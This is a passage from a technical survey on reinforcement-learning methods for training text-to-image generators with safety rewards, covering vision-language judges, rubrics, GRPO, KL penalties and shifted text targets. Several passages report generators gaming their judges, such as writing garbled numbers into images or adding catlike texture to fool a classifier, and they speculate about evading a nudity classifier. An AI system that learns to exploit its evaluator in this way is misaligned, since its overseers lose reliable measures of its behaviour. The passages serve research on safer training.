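GPT-4o rated the two images equally in about two-thirds of pairs and was right about all the others. It is a 2024 model, and newer ones may separate more pairs. LlavaGuard tied on about 94% of pairs and ImageGuard on all of them, though both are good classifiers, with F1 scores of about 0.84 on Unsafe Diffusion, a dataset of images labeled safe or unsafe. Most safe and unsafe images in such a dataset are easy to tell apart, but the images in a GRPO group come from the same prompt and generator, and often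 differ as little as the two in an MJ-Bench pair. Tied images give GRPO no training signal, so a judge can be accurate enough for a filter and still be nearly useless as a reward.

A judge with continuous scores almost never gives two images exactly the same score, but Chen and colleagues counted a pair as correct only if the safe image led by a set margin. A judge whose scores all lie close together will therefore tie often. GRPO has no such margin and magnifies even small differences, which helps only if those differences mostly favor the safer image. The 93.6% for LLaVA-Reward covers only the pairs with a clear lead. Its accuracy on the other 37% could be much lower. If it were no better than chance on those, its accuracy over all pairs would be about 78%. By the same calculation, GPT-4o would get 68% and LlavaGuard 52%.

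The reward head contributed a good deal to these results. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the cross-attention in the Phi version with a plain layer, accuracy fell from 55.2% to 39.7% with ties and from 92.1% to 81.1% without ties.

The last three judges in the table did worse than random guessing. CLIPScore gave the unsafe image the higher score in two-thirds of the pairs it decided, ImageReward in 61% and HPS-v2.1 in 59%. One likely reason is that these models also reward images for matching the prompt, which conflicts with safety when the prompt is unsafe. The inpainted images may also look less natural than the originals. A generator trained only on such a reward would tend to become less safe on prompts like these, and if the reward were combined with a safety reward, the two would often conflict. Reversing the sign of the preference reward would not help, since the generator would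 then learn to make ugly pictures that ignore the prompt.

### Writing a policy as a list of questions

A trainer can also split a long policy into a rubric, a list of short criteria that the judge checks one at a time. *RubricRL* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses OpenAI's o4-mini to write ten yes-or-no criteria for each prompt, for example that the image contains exactly one white cat. The same model then checks every generated image against each criterion, and the reward is the fraction of criteria met. This reward can take eleven values, so ties are less common than with a single verdict.

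Feng and colleagues tested the design on a generator built from the language model Phi-3. The generator scored 0.762 on GenEval before reinforcement learning, 0.787 after training with four criteria per prompt, and 0.847 after training with ten. Yes-or-no marks worked better than graded ones, which reached 0.817. The method also raised FLUX.1 Dev's score from 0.812 to 0.897.

None of RubricRL's default categories concerns safety. Users can edit the list, but adding a safety category would not be enough. The instructions to o4-mini require six or seven of the ten criteria to test whether the image matches the prompt. If the prompt requests a nude, some of these criteria will reward nudity, and failing a single safety criterion lowers the reward by only 0.1, as much as getting a color wrong. A safety rubric should therefore contain the same safety criteria for every prompt and give them much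 more weight. Setting the whole reward to zero if any of them fails would be stricter, but all unsafe images would then receive the same reward.

Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRubric-T2I*, use one list of rules for all prompts and learn it from examples. The procedure has four steps:

1. Google's Gemini 3 Flash receives pairs of images with the human preference for each pair, explains the preferences, and turns the explanations into general rules.
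2. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open-weight model, scores each image against each rule. The score is the probability of "yes".
3. A logistic regression finds the weights for the rules that best reproduce the human preferences. An L1 penalty, a cost proportional to the size of the weights, pushes the weights of redundant rules to zero, and at most 20 rules with positive weights remain.
4. Gemini examines pairs that the current rules rank wrongly and drafts new rules, and the process returns to step 2.

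Ten rounds of this required only 256 pairs. The reward for an image is the sum of its probabilities of "yes" for each rule, each multiplied by that rule's weight.

Kao and colleagues tested the rules on a benchmark of human preferences between generated images. When Qwen3-VL-8B scored one image at a time without any rules, it gave the preferred image the higher score in 26.5% of pairs and gave both images the same score in about 63%. With the learned rules, it was right in 62.5% of pairs. They then used the rules as the reward for training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO. The trained model's score on TIIF, a test of how well images follow instructions, rose from 65.3% to 71.6% on short prompts.

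These rules came from general preferences, so they describe what people like and may not cover safety at all. To learn a safety rubric, a trainer could use pairs in which one image violates the policy and the other doesn't. The trainer could then read the rules and their weights before training starts and remove any bad ones, such as a rule that penalizes all bare skin. LLaVA-Reward and Falconsai's classifier can't be inspected this way. Because the rule scores are summed, an image that fails a safety rule can still make up for it by scoring well on many others.

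### Cost, wording and refusals

Vision-language judges are much slower than small classifiers. Zhou and colleagues measured 0.35 seconds per image for LLaVA-Reward, 0.85 for ImageGuard and 4.30 for LlavaGuard, which spends much of its time writing the rationale. Kao and colleagues describe a representative training run as having 10,000 prompts with four images each. Scoring those 40,000 images one at a time would take just under 4 hours with LLaVA-Reward and about 48 hours with LlavaGuard, compared with 13 minutes at the speed recorded in Falconsai's log. With a rubric of 20 rules, each checked in a separate call, the same run requires 800,000 calls to the judge. The calls are independent, so a trainer with enough hardware can process many at once.

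A smaller judge takes less compute to run but may improve the generator less. When Feng and colleagues varied the model that checks the criteria, the Phi-3 generator reached 0.791 on GenEval with a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, 0.812 with a 32-billion-parameter version, and 0.847 with o4-mini. In a separate check, o4-mini's marks matched human judgments on 94.8% of 1,000 pairs of prompts and criteria. Most of those criteria were about visible facts such as counts and colors. Agreement on whether an image is degrading would probably be lower, since people often disagree about that.

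The wording of the request can change the result as much as the choice of model. In Chen and colleagues' tests on text alignment, InternVL, an open-weight model, judged 76% of pairs correctly when it rated images from 0 to 10, but 28% when it rated them from 0 to 5. The order of the images also matters if the judge receives both at once, a problem that scoring them separately avoids. On the safety pairs, Qwen-VL-Chat chose correctly 7% of the time when the safe image came first and 60% when it came second.

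Combining several wordings of the judge prompt can reduce dependence on any one of them. In *Calibrating MLLM as a judge via Multimodal Bayesian Prompt Ensembles*, Slyman (2025) weighted several judge prompts by the image's visual characteristics. This improved agreement with people and calibration, meaning how well the judge's stated confidence matches its accuracy. However, each extra wording adds another call per image during training. To make fewer calls, the trainer can instead compare a few wordings on about a hundred images from the untrained generator and then keep the best one fixed. The trainer should also keep the judge's version fixed, since an update to a hosted model could change the reward during training.

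A vision-language model may also refuse to rate an explicit image, particularly if it is a hosted model with its own safety training. There is little published evidence on how often this happens during reward training, but the training code needs a rule for it. Leaving the image out of its group is the worst choice if refusals mostly concern the most explicit images, because the generator would never receive a low reward for them. Treating a refusal as "unsafe" is more sensible, though it penalizes any harmless image that the model declines to rate, such as a medical illustration. Reading the probability of "yes" gives a score even when the written answer would have been a refusal, and a reward head always gives one.

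### Few tests in actual training

Very few experiments have used a vision-language model to supply the safety signal during a generator's training. In one, Kumar and colleagues tested a variant of their method that applied a fixed penalty to images that LLaVA, an open vision-language model, judged to match an unsafe description. Most safety rewards still come from classifiers. *ForceForget* (2026) uses the "Neutral" and "Porn" scores of an NSFW classifier, and Han and Lee combine NudeNet with OpenAI's moderation service. The survey by Liu and colleagues divides research on GRPO for generators into 16 directions, none of which is safety.

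Chen and colleagues also made the broadest comparison. They fine-tuned six copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5, each on the preferences of a different judge, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected images without a separate reward model. People then ranked the copies by the safety of their images on 100 prompts, with 1 as the best rank. The copy trained on feedback from Google's Gemini Ultra had the best average rank, 1.64, followed by the GPT-4o copy at 1.89. The copy trained on HPS-v2.1, the only judge that was not a vision-language model, came last at 2.39. This fits HPS-v2.1's poor accuracy on the safety pairs, but the copy trained on the open-weight InternVL did hardly better, at 2.35. Strict rankings of six models would average 3.5, so the raters must have judged many images equally safe. The ranking did not include the original Stable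 Diffusion 1.5, so it cannot show whether fine-tuning made any of the copies safer.

Zhou and colleagues tested LLaVA-Reward's accuracy and used it to guide generation, but did not train a generator with it. To guide generation, they ran four candidates for each prompt and continued with the more promising ones. This raised the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion XL from 0.563 to 0.645, but the reward was a version trained on overall human preferences, not the safety adapter.

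Feng and colleagues tried LLaVA-Reward as a reward for reinforcement learning, to compare it with their rubrics for prompt-following. It raised FLUX.1 Dev's GenEval score from 0.812 to 0.825, but the scores of the Phi-3 generator and Qwen-Image barely changed. The safety adapter might do better, since LLaVA-Reward is much more accurate on MJ-Bench's safety pairs than on its text-alignment pairs, about two-thirds of which it judged correctly.

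## Turning the score into updates of the generator

The judge scores a finished picture, but the generator produces that picture through dozens of small changes to a noisy latent. Training has to convert that single score into an update to the weights used in all of those steps. Black and colleagues found a way to do this, and Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023) independently found the same one in *DPOK*. The later algorithms in this section build on it.

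### Denoising as a series of decisions

Reinforcement learning treats a task as a series of decisions. At each point there is a state, an action, a policy that gives the probability of each possible action, and sometimes a reward. Denoising fits this description as follows:

- The state is the prompt c, the step number t and the current noisy latent x_t.
- The action is the next, slightly less noisy latent, x_{t−1}.
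- The policy is the probability distribution from which the sampler draws x_{t−1}.
- The reward is zero at every step except the last, when the judge scores the finished image x₀.

The step number counts down from T, where the latent is pure noise, to 0.

To make an image more likely, the trainer has to know how its probability depends on the weights. The probability of a finished image is impractical to calculate, because a vast number of different chains of latents could have led to it. The probability of a single step is easy. The network's output determines a mean, μ, and the sampler adds random noise with a fixed standard deviation σ_t, so the next latent follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution. Its log-probability is

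log p(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) = −‖x_{t−1} − μ‖² / (2σ_t²) + constant

The closer the next latent lies to the mean, the more probable it was.

### The policy gradient

The aim is to maximize the expected reward, J. A gradient, written ∇, is the direction in which a small change to the weights would increase a quantity fastest. If τ is a whole chain of latents from noise to image, then

∇J = ∫ r(x₀) ∇p(τ) dτ = ∫ r(x₀) p(τ) ∇log p(τ) dτ

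The second form follows from the rule ∇p = p ∇log p, and it matters because an integral weighted by p(τ) is an average over chains that the generator itself produces. The probability of a chain is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so its logarithm is a sum. The starting noise doesn't depend on the weights and drops out. This leaves the policy gradient:

∇J = average over generated images of r(x₀) × Σ_t ∇log p(x_{t−1} | x_t, c)

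The reward appears only as a multiplier, which is why the algorithm needs nothing from the judge except its score.

For a Gaussian step, the gradient of the log-probability is

∇log p = (x_{t−1} − μ) / σ_t² × ∇μ

The difference x_{t−1} − μ is the random noise the sampler added. A positive multiplier therefore moves the mean toward the latent the sampler drew, and a negative one moves it away. Suppose one number in the latent has a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.10, and the sampler draws 0.58. The factor in front of ∇μ is 0.08/0.10² = 8. If the finished image is safe and has a multiplier of 0.85, the push on the mean is +6.8, and if it is unsafe and has a multiplier of −0.85, the push is −6.8. The learning rate then reduces this to a tiny change in the weights.

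Most of the noise in any one image is unrelated to whether the image is safe, so most of the update from that image is random with respect to safety. The random parts cancel out only over many images, so the method needs thousands.

Another problem with using a safety reward between 0 and 1 as a multiplier is that it is never negative, so training would push the generator toward even the worst images, only less strongly than toward the others. Trainers therefore subtract an estimate of the expected reward, called a baseline. The difference, called the advantage, is positive for better-than-expected images and negative for worse ones. Subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average gradient as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the action. Since probabilities add up to 1, the average of ∇log p over all possible actions is ∫ ∇p = ∇1 = 0, and multiplying it by a baseline still gives zero.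 But a good baseline makes the gradient estimate much less noisy. The main difference between the algorithms below is how they choose the baseline.

### DDPO: several updates from one batch

Denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), introduced by Black and colleagues, generates and scores 256 images per round, with 50 denoising steps each. It subtracts a baseline from each reward, which is the running average of past rewards for the same prompt. It then divides the result by the running standard deviation of those rewards, so that prompts with widely varying scores don't dominate.

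The simplest version makes one update and throws the images away. A second version splits them into four groups of 64 and makes an update with each, which gave slightly higher rewards for the same number of scored images. After the first of these updates, however, the remaining images come from a slightly outdated generator. DDPO corrects for this with an importance ratio:

ρ_t = p_new(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) / p_old(x_{t−1} | x_t, c)

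A ratio of 1.1 means that the updated generator is 10% more likely to take the same step. Weighting each step by its ratio makes the old images stand in for new ones, but the correction becomes unreliable as the two versions of the generator move apart. DDPO therefore borrows clipping from an earlier algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO). With advantage A and clip range ε, the trainer maximizes

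min(ρ_t A, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

where the clip function cuts the ratio off at the two limits. For a good image, a step stops contributing to the gradient once its ratio exceeds 1 + ε. For a bad image, it stops once its ratio falls below 1 − ε. Black and colleagues found that they needed a clip range of 0.0001, far smaller than is usual in reinforcement learning. Each round can therefore change the generator only slightly, but a run of 50,000 images has about 195 rounds. Such a run took about four hours on a pod of Google's TPU chips.

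"Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning" compares DDPO with reward-weighted regression, which treats the finished images as new training data and gives high-scoring ones more weight. Reward-weighted regression ignores the individual denoising steps and relies on an approximate probability for the whole image. DDPO reached higher rewards on all three tasks tested: making images easier to compress, harder to compress, and more attractive.

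An implementation also has to account for classifier-free guidance, a standard technique in which the network makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and the sampler exaggerates the difference. When Black and colleagues trained only the prediction with the prompt, results deteriorated quickly after the first round, probably because the two predictions had become inconsistent with each other. They solved the problem by using the guided combination of the two in training as well as in sampling.

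### The KL penalty

Clipping limits how far the generator can move in one round, but not over a whole run. When Black and colleagues rewarded images for being hard to compress, the generator eventually produced nothing but noise. When they used LLaVA to reward pictures with the right number of animals, the generator learned to write something like the number into the picture, such as "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. A vision-language safety judge might have a similar weakness, for example if a reassuring caption in the picture raised its score.

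A KL penalty discourages such drift. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and the penalty grows as the trained generator's distribution moves away from the original's. For finished images this divergence is as hard to calculate as their probabilities. Fan and colleagues proved that it can't exceed the sum of the divergences at the individual steps, and used that sum instead. Since both versions of the generator add noise with the same standard deviation, each term is simple:

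KL at step t = ‖μ_new − μ_original‖² / (2σ_t²)

In the one-number example, moving the mean from 0.50 to 0.52 would incur a penalty of 0.0004/0.02 = 0.02. The trainer also has to run the original network on every latent, which takes extra time. This needs little extra memory with LoRA, because switching off the add-on restores the original network.

DPOK, the algorithm of Fan and colleagues, maximizes α times the reward minus β times this sum. They tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with ImageReward as the reward, training a separate model on 20,000 images for each of four prompts. Eight raters preferred DPOK's images, for both text alignment and quality, to those of a model fine-tuned on the same number of images from the original generator. For the prompt "A green colored rabbit", a model trained without the penalty sometimes produced oversaturated colors and unnatural shapes.

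Other experiments make the penalty look less important. Black and colleagues trained one model without a KL penalty, using DPOK's reward and nearly the same four prompts, and got better scores than DPOK on all of them. However, the aesthetic score, which was not part of the reward, began to fall within 25,000 images for the prompt about four wolves. They also cite research suggesting that a KL penalty may achieve no more than early stopping. Clark and colleagues trained models on one preference score and tested them on another. Scaling down the LoRA add-on after training preserved more of the second score than either early stopping or a KL penalty, although they computed the penalty only at the last denoising step.

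In safety training, the penalty pulls the trained generator back toward unsafe images on unsafe prompts, because the original generator produces them. If the penalty applied exactly to finished images, the best trade-off between reward and penalty would multiply each image's original probability by exp(αr/β), then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Suppose that safe images have a reward of 1 and unsafe ones 0, and that the original generator answers a prompt safely 10% of the time. With α/β = 3, safe images gain a factor of about 20 over unsafe ones, but the trained generator would still answer safely only 69% of the time. Reaching 99.9% would require α/β of about 9. On harmless prompts, nearly all images already have the same reward, so the same penalty would hold the generator close to its original behavior with little effect on safety.

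Fan and colleagues set the reward weight α to 10 and the penalty weight β to 0.01. With a ratio of 1,000, the generator that best balances reward and penalty would barely resemble the original, so the penalty probably worked mainly by slowing the drift during a short run. A trainer could also apply a stronger penalty to harmless prompts than to unsafe ones.

### GRPO: comparing images from the same prompt

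GRPO, which researchers first developed for language models, uses the average reward of the group as the baseline. The advantage of image i is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

GRPO then updates the generator with the same importance ratios and clipping as DDPO. It needs no record of past rewards, so it can use prompts that occur only once in training.

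Suppose four images for one prompt have unsafe probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, and the reward is 1 minus that probability. The first row of the table shows the result, and the other rows show groups whose rewards are closer together.

| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.354 | −1.13, −0.85, 0.85, 1.13 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.9875 | 0.0043 | 0.58, 0.58, −1.73, 0.58 |
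| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

In the first group, GRPO pushes the generator toward the two safe images and away from the two unsafe ones, as intended.

All four images in the second group are safe, and a difference of 0.01 is probably noise in the classifier. But the third image has an advantage of −1.73, larger in size than any in the first group, so GRPO pushes hardest against a safe image. This becomes more common as training succeeds, because more groups consist entirely of safe images. One remedy is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of the group. If the batch's standard deviation were 0.3, the third image's advantage would be −0.025. The trainer could also skip any group whose rewards differ by less than the classifier's usual error.

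The same division is useful when every image in a group is unsafe, because it gives the generator a direction to move in before it has produced any safe image. It also means that a positive advantage doesn't show that an image is acceptable.

The last group has no effect, because every reward equals the mean. Its standard deviation is also zero, so programs usually add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. With a yes-or-no judge, most groups in training can be tied like this. If the generator answers a prompt safely 5% of the time, a group of four images contains no safe image 81% of the time. With 16 images, this falls to 44%, but each group takes four times as long to generate.

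Training on other prompts can help a model with a prompt it never gets right. Black and colleagues report that the original Stable Diffusion never produced a correct picture for some of their prompts, such as a dolphin riding a bike. Results for these prompts would have been unlikely to improve if the model had trained on them alone, but they did improve when training also included easier combinations of animals and activities. Liu and colleagues address the problem more directly with VGPO, which adds a term based on the absolute reward so that the training signal doesn't vanish when all the scores in a group are similar.

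### Adding randomness to flow models

A trainer can rank images that a flow model such as FLUX generates from different starting noise. But the starting noise determines each step of the standard sampler, so the steps have no probabilities for the trainer to raise or lower.

Flow-GRPO solves this by replacing the fixed path with a random one. In the notation of Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-Guard*, a noisy latent is x_t = (1 − t)·image + t·noise, with t running from 1 to 0 during generation, and the network predicts the velocity v = noise − image. A step of size Δ becomes

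x_{t−Δ} = x_t − Δ [v + (σ_t² / 2t)(x_t + (1 − t)v)] + σ_t √Δ × random noise

Without the terms that contain σ_t, this is the ordinary sampler. The last term adds fresh noise, which alone would leave the latent too noisy for the next step, and the middle term corrects for this. Substituting the definitions of x_t and v shows that x_t + (1 − t)v is the network's estimate of the noise in the latent. Each step removes a little more of this estimated noise than usual and adds a matching amount of new noise. The latents at each noise level keep roughly the same distribution, but each step is now Gaussian, so the formulas for the policy gradient, importance ratio and KL penalty apply again.

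Flow-GRPO adds more fresh noise early in generation than late. It uses σ_t = η √(t/(1 − t)), where η is a constant set by the trainer. This is 3η at t = 0.9, when the latent is mostly noise, and η/3 at t = 0.1, when the picture is nearly finished. The generator therefore varies composition much more than fine detail, which suits safety training because composition usually determines whether a person is nude. Flow-GRPO also keeps a KL penalty, and saves time by using fewer denoising steps during training. Liu and colleagues report that it raised accuracy on GenEval from 63% to 95%.

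Wang and colleagues found that clipping works less well in diffusion models than in language models. If an update has moved the mean of a Gaussian step by d standard deviations of the step's noise, the logarithm of the importance ratio averages −d²/2, so the ratio tends to be below 1. When d = 1, it exceeds 1 only about 31% of the time. Because the steps of good images seldom reach the upper clipping limit, clipping hardly restrains the push toward those images. It does restrain the push away from bad images, whose steps often reach the lower limit. The spread of the ratios also varies with the noise level, so a single clip range is too tight for late steps and too loose for early ones.

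In the GRPO-Guard paper's experiments with Flow-GRPO, the reward kept rising while image quality, variety and text alignment fell sharply. GRPO-Guard shifts and rescales the log ratios so that they center on zero with a similar spread at every step, and it evens out gradient sizes across steps. This greatly reduced the damage on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.1-dev without a strong KL penalty. The tests used rewards for correct lettering, GenEval and human preference. The problem with the log ratios comes from the Gaussian steps, not the reward, so it should affect safety training too.

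### One score for dozens of steps

DDPO and GRPO give every step of an image the same advantage. If the first ten of 50 steps determine that the image will show a nude figure, and the other 40 only refine the skin, lighting and background, all 50 still receive the same penalty. Over many images, the harmless steps will receive about as many rewards as penalties and the errors will cancel, but generating that many images wastes a lot of computing time.

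Liu and colleagues describe several ways to assign credit more precisely. G²RPO adds randomness at only one step per image, so any difference in reward must come from that step. BranchGRPO lets several images share their early steps and then split, so comparing the branches isolates the effect of the split. A flow model can estimate the finished picture from any noisy latent, so DenseGRPO scores this estimate before and after each step and treats the difference as that step's reward. A safety classifier used this way would have to score blurry early estimates that look unlike the pictures it was built for. Step-by-step rewards can also train a separate controller that steers a frozen generator.

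Vysotskyi and colleagues chose another approach for their nudity experiment, Critic-Guided Reinforcement Unlearning. They trained a second network, the critic, to predict the final reward from the prompt, the step number and the noisy latent. The advantage at each step is the actual reward minus the critic's prediction:

A_t = r(x₀) − V(x_t, c, t)

Suppose an image ends with a reward of 0.9, and the critic predicts 0.3 at the start, 0.4 after ten steps, 0.85 after 20 and 0.9 near the end. Subtracting each prediction from the reward gives advantages of 0.6, 0.5, 0.05 and 0. The early steps, when the outcome was still uncertain, receive most of the credit. With a fixed baseline of 0.3, all 50 steps would receive 0.6. The critic is only a partial solution because the first ten steps receive at least as much credit as steps 10 to 20, when whatever made this image safe happened.

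The critic's prediction depends only on the current state, so by the argument above it doesn't change the average gradient. A poor critic only makes the gradient noisier. DPOK had already used a similar network in some of its experiments, and Fan and colleagues report that the network raised the ImageReward score for "A dog on the moon" from 0.86 to 1.51.

Vysotskyi and colleagues' critic uses Stable Diffusion's decoder to turn each noisy latent into a picture, then passes the picture to a CLIP image encoder. Extra layers adjust the encoder's internal values according to the step number, because the same blur means different things at early and late steps. They first trained the critic on images from the original generator, then continued training it alongside the generator. In a test with 20 kinds of object, the critic identified the right kind from noisy latents 43% of the time, compared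 with 30% for a version that didn't receive the step number and 5% for random guessing.

### Results of the nudity experiment

Vysotskyi and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with LoRA, using 1 minus Falconsai's unsafe probability as the reward. The prompts were captions of images from a public NSFW dataset, written by LLaVA, which was instructed to mention any nudity. Each training run took two to five hours on one Nvidia H100. The settings they list for object removal imply about 1,600 to 4,000 generated images per run, far fewer than the 20,000 or more in the DPOK and DDPO experiments.

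They then generated images from the I2P prompts and counted exposed body parts with NudeNet, a detector not used in the reward, at a threshold of 0.6.

| Detected region | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Female breasts | 266 | 17 |
| Genitals | 25 | 2 |
| Buttocks | 29 | 7 |
| Male chests | 42 | 0 |
| Armpits, bellies and feet | 381 | 14 |
| Total | 743 | 40 |

The total fell by 95%. The count for female breasts, genitals and buttocks alone fell from 320 to 26, or by 92%. The comparison is slightly uneven because the baseline is version 1.4, while the trained model started from version 1.5. Published totals for the unmodified version 1.4 also vary, but by far less than this drop.

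The trained model's CLIP score was 30.27, compared with 31.34 for Stable Diffusion 1.4, so text alignment fell somewhat. Vysotskyi and colleagues suggest that this happens particularly when prompts are suggestive. But they describe the score as an average over 30,000 prompts from MJHQ, a general collection, so the model may also follow ordinary prompts less well.

Reinforcement learning did not clearly beat other ways of removing nudity. In the same comparison, CPE also left 40 detections, with a CLIP score of 31.19, and SAeUron left 18, with a score of 30.89. Neither method uses a safety reward. On a separate set of nudity prompts, the model trained with the critic produced no nudity from the original prompts, but an attack that rewrites them succeeded 9.67% of the time. Two of the 11 other methods in that test resisted the attack better.

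It is also unclear how much the critic contributed. Vysotskyi and colleagues compared their algorithm with DDPO only on the aesthetic reward, where it learned faster and had less noisy gradients. They did not train a version without the critic for nudity removal, or compare the critic with GRPO's group average.

Their object-removal experiments show the side effects more clearly. They trained 20 models, each to stop drawing one kind of object, using only prompts that ask for that object. On average, the unwanted object disappeared from 95% of images, but a classifier recognized the other 19 kinds in only 82% of the images meant to show them. For the model that had stopped drawing fish, the figure was 65%. Nothing in the training directly prevented this damage, since it included no harmless prompts and no term that rewarded keeping other abilities.

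Vysotskyi and colleagues acknowledge this gap and several other limits. The result can be no better than the classifier, and the generator may learn to produce images that the classifier misjudges. The training requires so much computation that quick experiments are difficult. It may also teach the generator to avoid a concept without erasing it, in which case new prompts or further fine-tuning could bring the concept back.

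### Differentiating through the classifier

Direct Reward Fine-Tuning (DRaFT), by Clark and colleagues, uses the gradient of the judge's score. It backpropagates from the score through the classifier to the pixels, through the decoder to the latent, and through the denoising steps to the generator's weights.

The reward's gradient provides far more information per image than the score alone. A 512 by 512 color picture consists of 786,432 numbers, and the gradient shows whether raising each one would make the score better or worse. Policy gradient methods must estimate this from one number per picture. On the aesthetic reward, the fastest version of DRaFT learned more than 200 times faster than DDPO. Using the reward's gradient also doesn't require scores to vary within a group. Four images that all have an unsafe probability of 0.97 would give GRPO no learning signal, but each still has a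 gradient that points toward a safer picture.

The direct method has the stricter requirement that every operation between the weights and the score be differentiable, meaning that a small change in its input produces a small, calculable change in its output. This rules out commercial moderation services, written verdicts from a vision-language model, and any reward with a threshold, which is flat everywhere except at the threshold. But the raw scores of an object detector are usable. Clark and colleagues used the detector OWL-ViT to remove people from pictures of a farmers' market by penalizing the scores and sizes of the boxes around them. The same approach might work with the body parts that NudeNet detects, if the trainer uses the scores from before NudeNet discards weak detections.

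Log-odds are also a better choice here than 1 minus the unsafe probability, which gives a weak signal on the worst images. Dividing by the group's standard deviation would restore that signal, but there is no such division here.

Memory is another obstacle, because calculating the exact gradient requires the intermediate results of all 50 denoising steps. Clark and colleagues reduced memory use by storing only the latent at each step, recomputing the rest when needed, and training only a LoRA add-on. They then found that going back through all the steps made the gradients extremely large, and that training worked better with only the last few steps or even just the last one. The last step can hardly change a picture's composition, but all the steps use the same weights, so the training still changed the whole process.

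Their 2023 safety experiment with the prompt "swimsuit" used an NSFW classifier in this way. They describe a shift from people to garments but give no count of unsafe images before and after, and no check with a second classifier. The prompt is also easy because it has an obvious safe interpretation that the original generator could already draw. The experiment shows that a classifier's gradient can steer a generator toward such an interpretation, but not how well this works on explicit prompts.

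Direct gradients also make it easy for the generator to exploit a classifier's weaknesses. Clark and colleagues trained the generator so that an image classifier would mistake its pictures of mice, dogs and bears for cats. The generator kept each animal's shape but gave it a catlike texture, which was enough to fool the classifier. A generator trained this way for safety might likewise learn to change the texture of skin but leave the figure nude. Clark and colleagues also tried, with little success, to prevent the loss of variety. Randomly disabling as much as 95% of the aesthetic classifier during training did not stop it, and rewarding differences between images made the pictures overly stylized.

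## Choosing prompts and rewarding the answer to an unsafe request

A reward for text alignment makes a generator more useful on most prompts, but it works against safety on unsafe ones, because the picture that best matches a request for a nude is a nude. Suppose a GRPO group for such a request contains three explicit pictures and one of the same person in a coat. A reward based on CLIP score would probably give the clothed picture the lowest advantage, and the update would make such pictures rarer, even though the training is meant to make the generator safer on these prompts.

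Leaving unsafe prompts out of training avoids the conflict, but gives the generator no practice in answering them. Kumar and colleagues make this criticism of earlier work that trained only on curated safe prompts. Adding a safety score to the alignment score doesn't resolve the conflict, since the two still favor different images and the outcome depends on their weights. *FlowErase-RL*, for example, reports that when the reward for removing objects and artistic styles included similarity to the original prompt, removal became much less effective and the generator's other abilities hardly benefited.

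### Four ways to score the answer

Suppose the prompt asks for a nude in a sunlit garden, and the generator produces the three images in the table. The numbers are invented to show how the choice of reward changes which image scores highest.

| Image | Similarity to the original prompt | Safety alone | Negated similarity | Similarity to a clean prompt | Similarity to a shifted target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
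| Nude in the garden | 0.28 | 0.03 | −0.28 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Clothed person in the garden | 0.22 | 0.98 | −0.22 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Empty meadow | 0.08 | 0.99 | −0.08 | 0.12 | 0.13 |

Vysotskyi and colleagues scored safety alone, so their reward rates the clothed person and the meadow equally and does not encourage the generator to keep the garden. The generator may still draw something close to the request, because a policy gradient can only reinforce images that the generator already produces, and few of its answers to a portrait prompt will be meadows. In their object-removal experiments, they often saw another plausible subject replace the unwanted one.

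Negating the alignment score makes matters worse. The meadow now beats the clothed person, and a picture of nothing recognizable might beat both.

A clean prompt describes the same scene without the unsafe part. In *FlowErase-RL*, for example, GPT-4 wrote a nudity-free counterpart for each nudity prompt. An image of the person clothed then scores highest. However, a person or model has to write a counterpart for every unsafe prompt, and some prompts have no obvious one, such as those that describe only a sexual act and leave very little once it is removed.

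Kumar and colleagues' training method, SafeDiffusion-R1, moves the prompt's vector toward safety before comparing it with the image, so the prompt itself doesn't have to be rewritten.

### Shifting the text target

SafeDiffusion-R1 takes its image and text vectors from HPSv2, a CLIP-based model of human preferences. The MJ-Bench results for HPSv2's successor, HPS-v2.1, suggest that such a model would be a poor safety judge if used unchanged.

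The method begins with two short lists of phrases, called anchors. Kumar and colleagues use five safe anchors, such as "a wholesome, PG-rated photo", and three unsafe ones, such as "pornographic material". They average the text vectors in each list, subtract the unsafe average from the safe one, and scale the difference to length 1:

v = (mean safe − mean unsafe) / ‖mean safe − mean unsafe‖

The result, v, is the safety direction. It stays fixed throughout training.

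The same direction provides a test for unsafe prompts. If z is the prompt's vector, also of length 1, the test score is s = z · v. This is negative exactly when the prompt is more similar, on average, to the unsafe anchors than to the safe ones. For such a prompt, the method replaces z with a shifted target:

z′ = (z + αv) / ‖z + αv‖

The constant α sets the strength of the shift, and Kumar and colleagues use 0.5. The reward is i · z′, the similarity between the image's vector i and the shifted target z′. The generator still receives the original prompt, so it has to learn to produce a picture that fits the safer target even when the prompt asks for a nude.

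In the garden example, suppose s = −0.30. The length of z + αv is √(1 − 0.30 + 0.25), or about 0.975, and the shifted target's similarity to v is (−0.30 + 0.50)/0.975 = 0.21. The target is now on the safe side, but it still contains all of the original vector, including the part that represents the garden.

Writing out the reward shows what the shift does:

i · z′ = (i · z + α i · v) / ‖z + αv‖

All images for one prompt have the same denominator, so GRPO's normalization removes it. The shifted reward is therefore equivalent to the ordinary alignment score plus α times the image's similarity to the safety direction. If that similarity is −0.42 for the nude, 0.04 for the clothed person and 0.10 for the meadow, the formula gives the rewards in the last column of the table. Their scale is realistic, since Kumar and colleagues report rewards of about 0.25 to 0.30 on harmless prompts and below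 0.08 for explicit images after the shift.

The quantity i · v is itself a safety score, which compares the image with safe and unsafe text much as Stable Diffusion's own checker compares it with sensitive concepts. As Kumar and colleagues emphasize, the method needs no separately trained safety classifier, but it can fail in the same way as any other CLIP-based judge, for example if the encoder places a painted nude close to "a wholesome, PG-rated photo".

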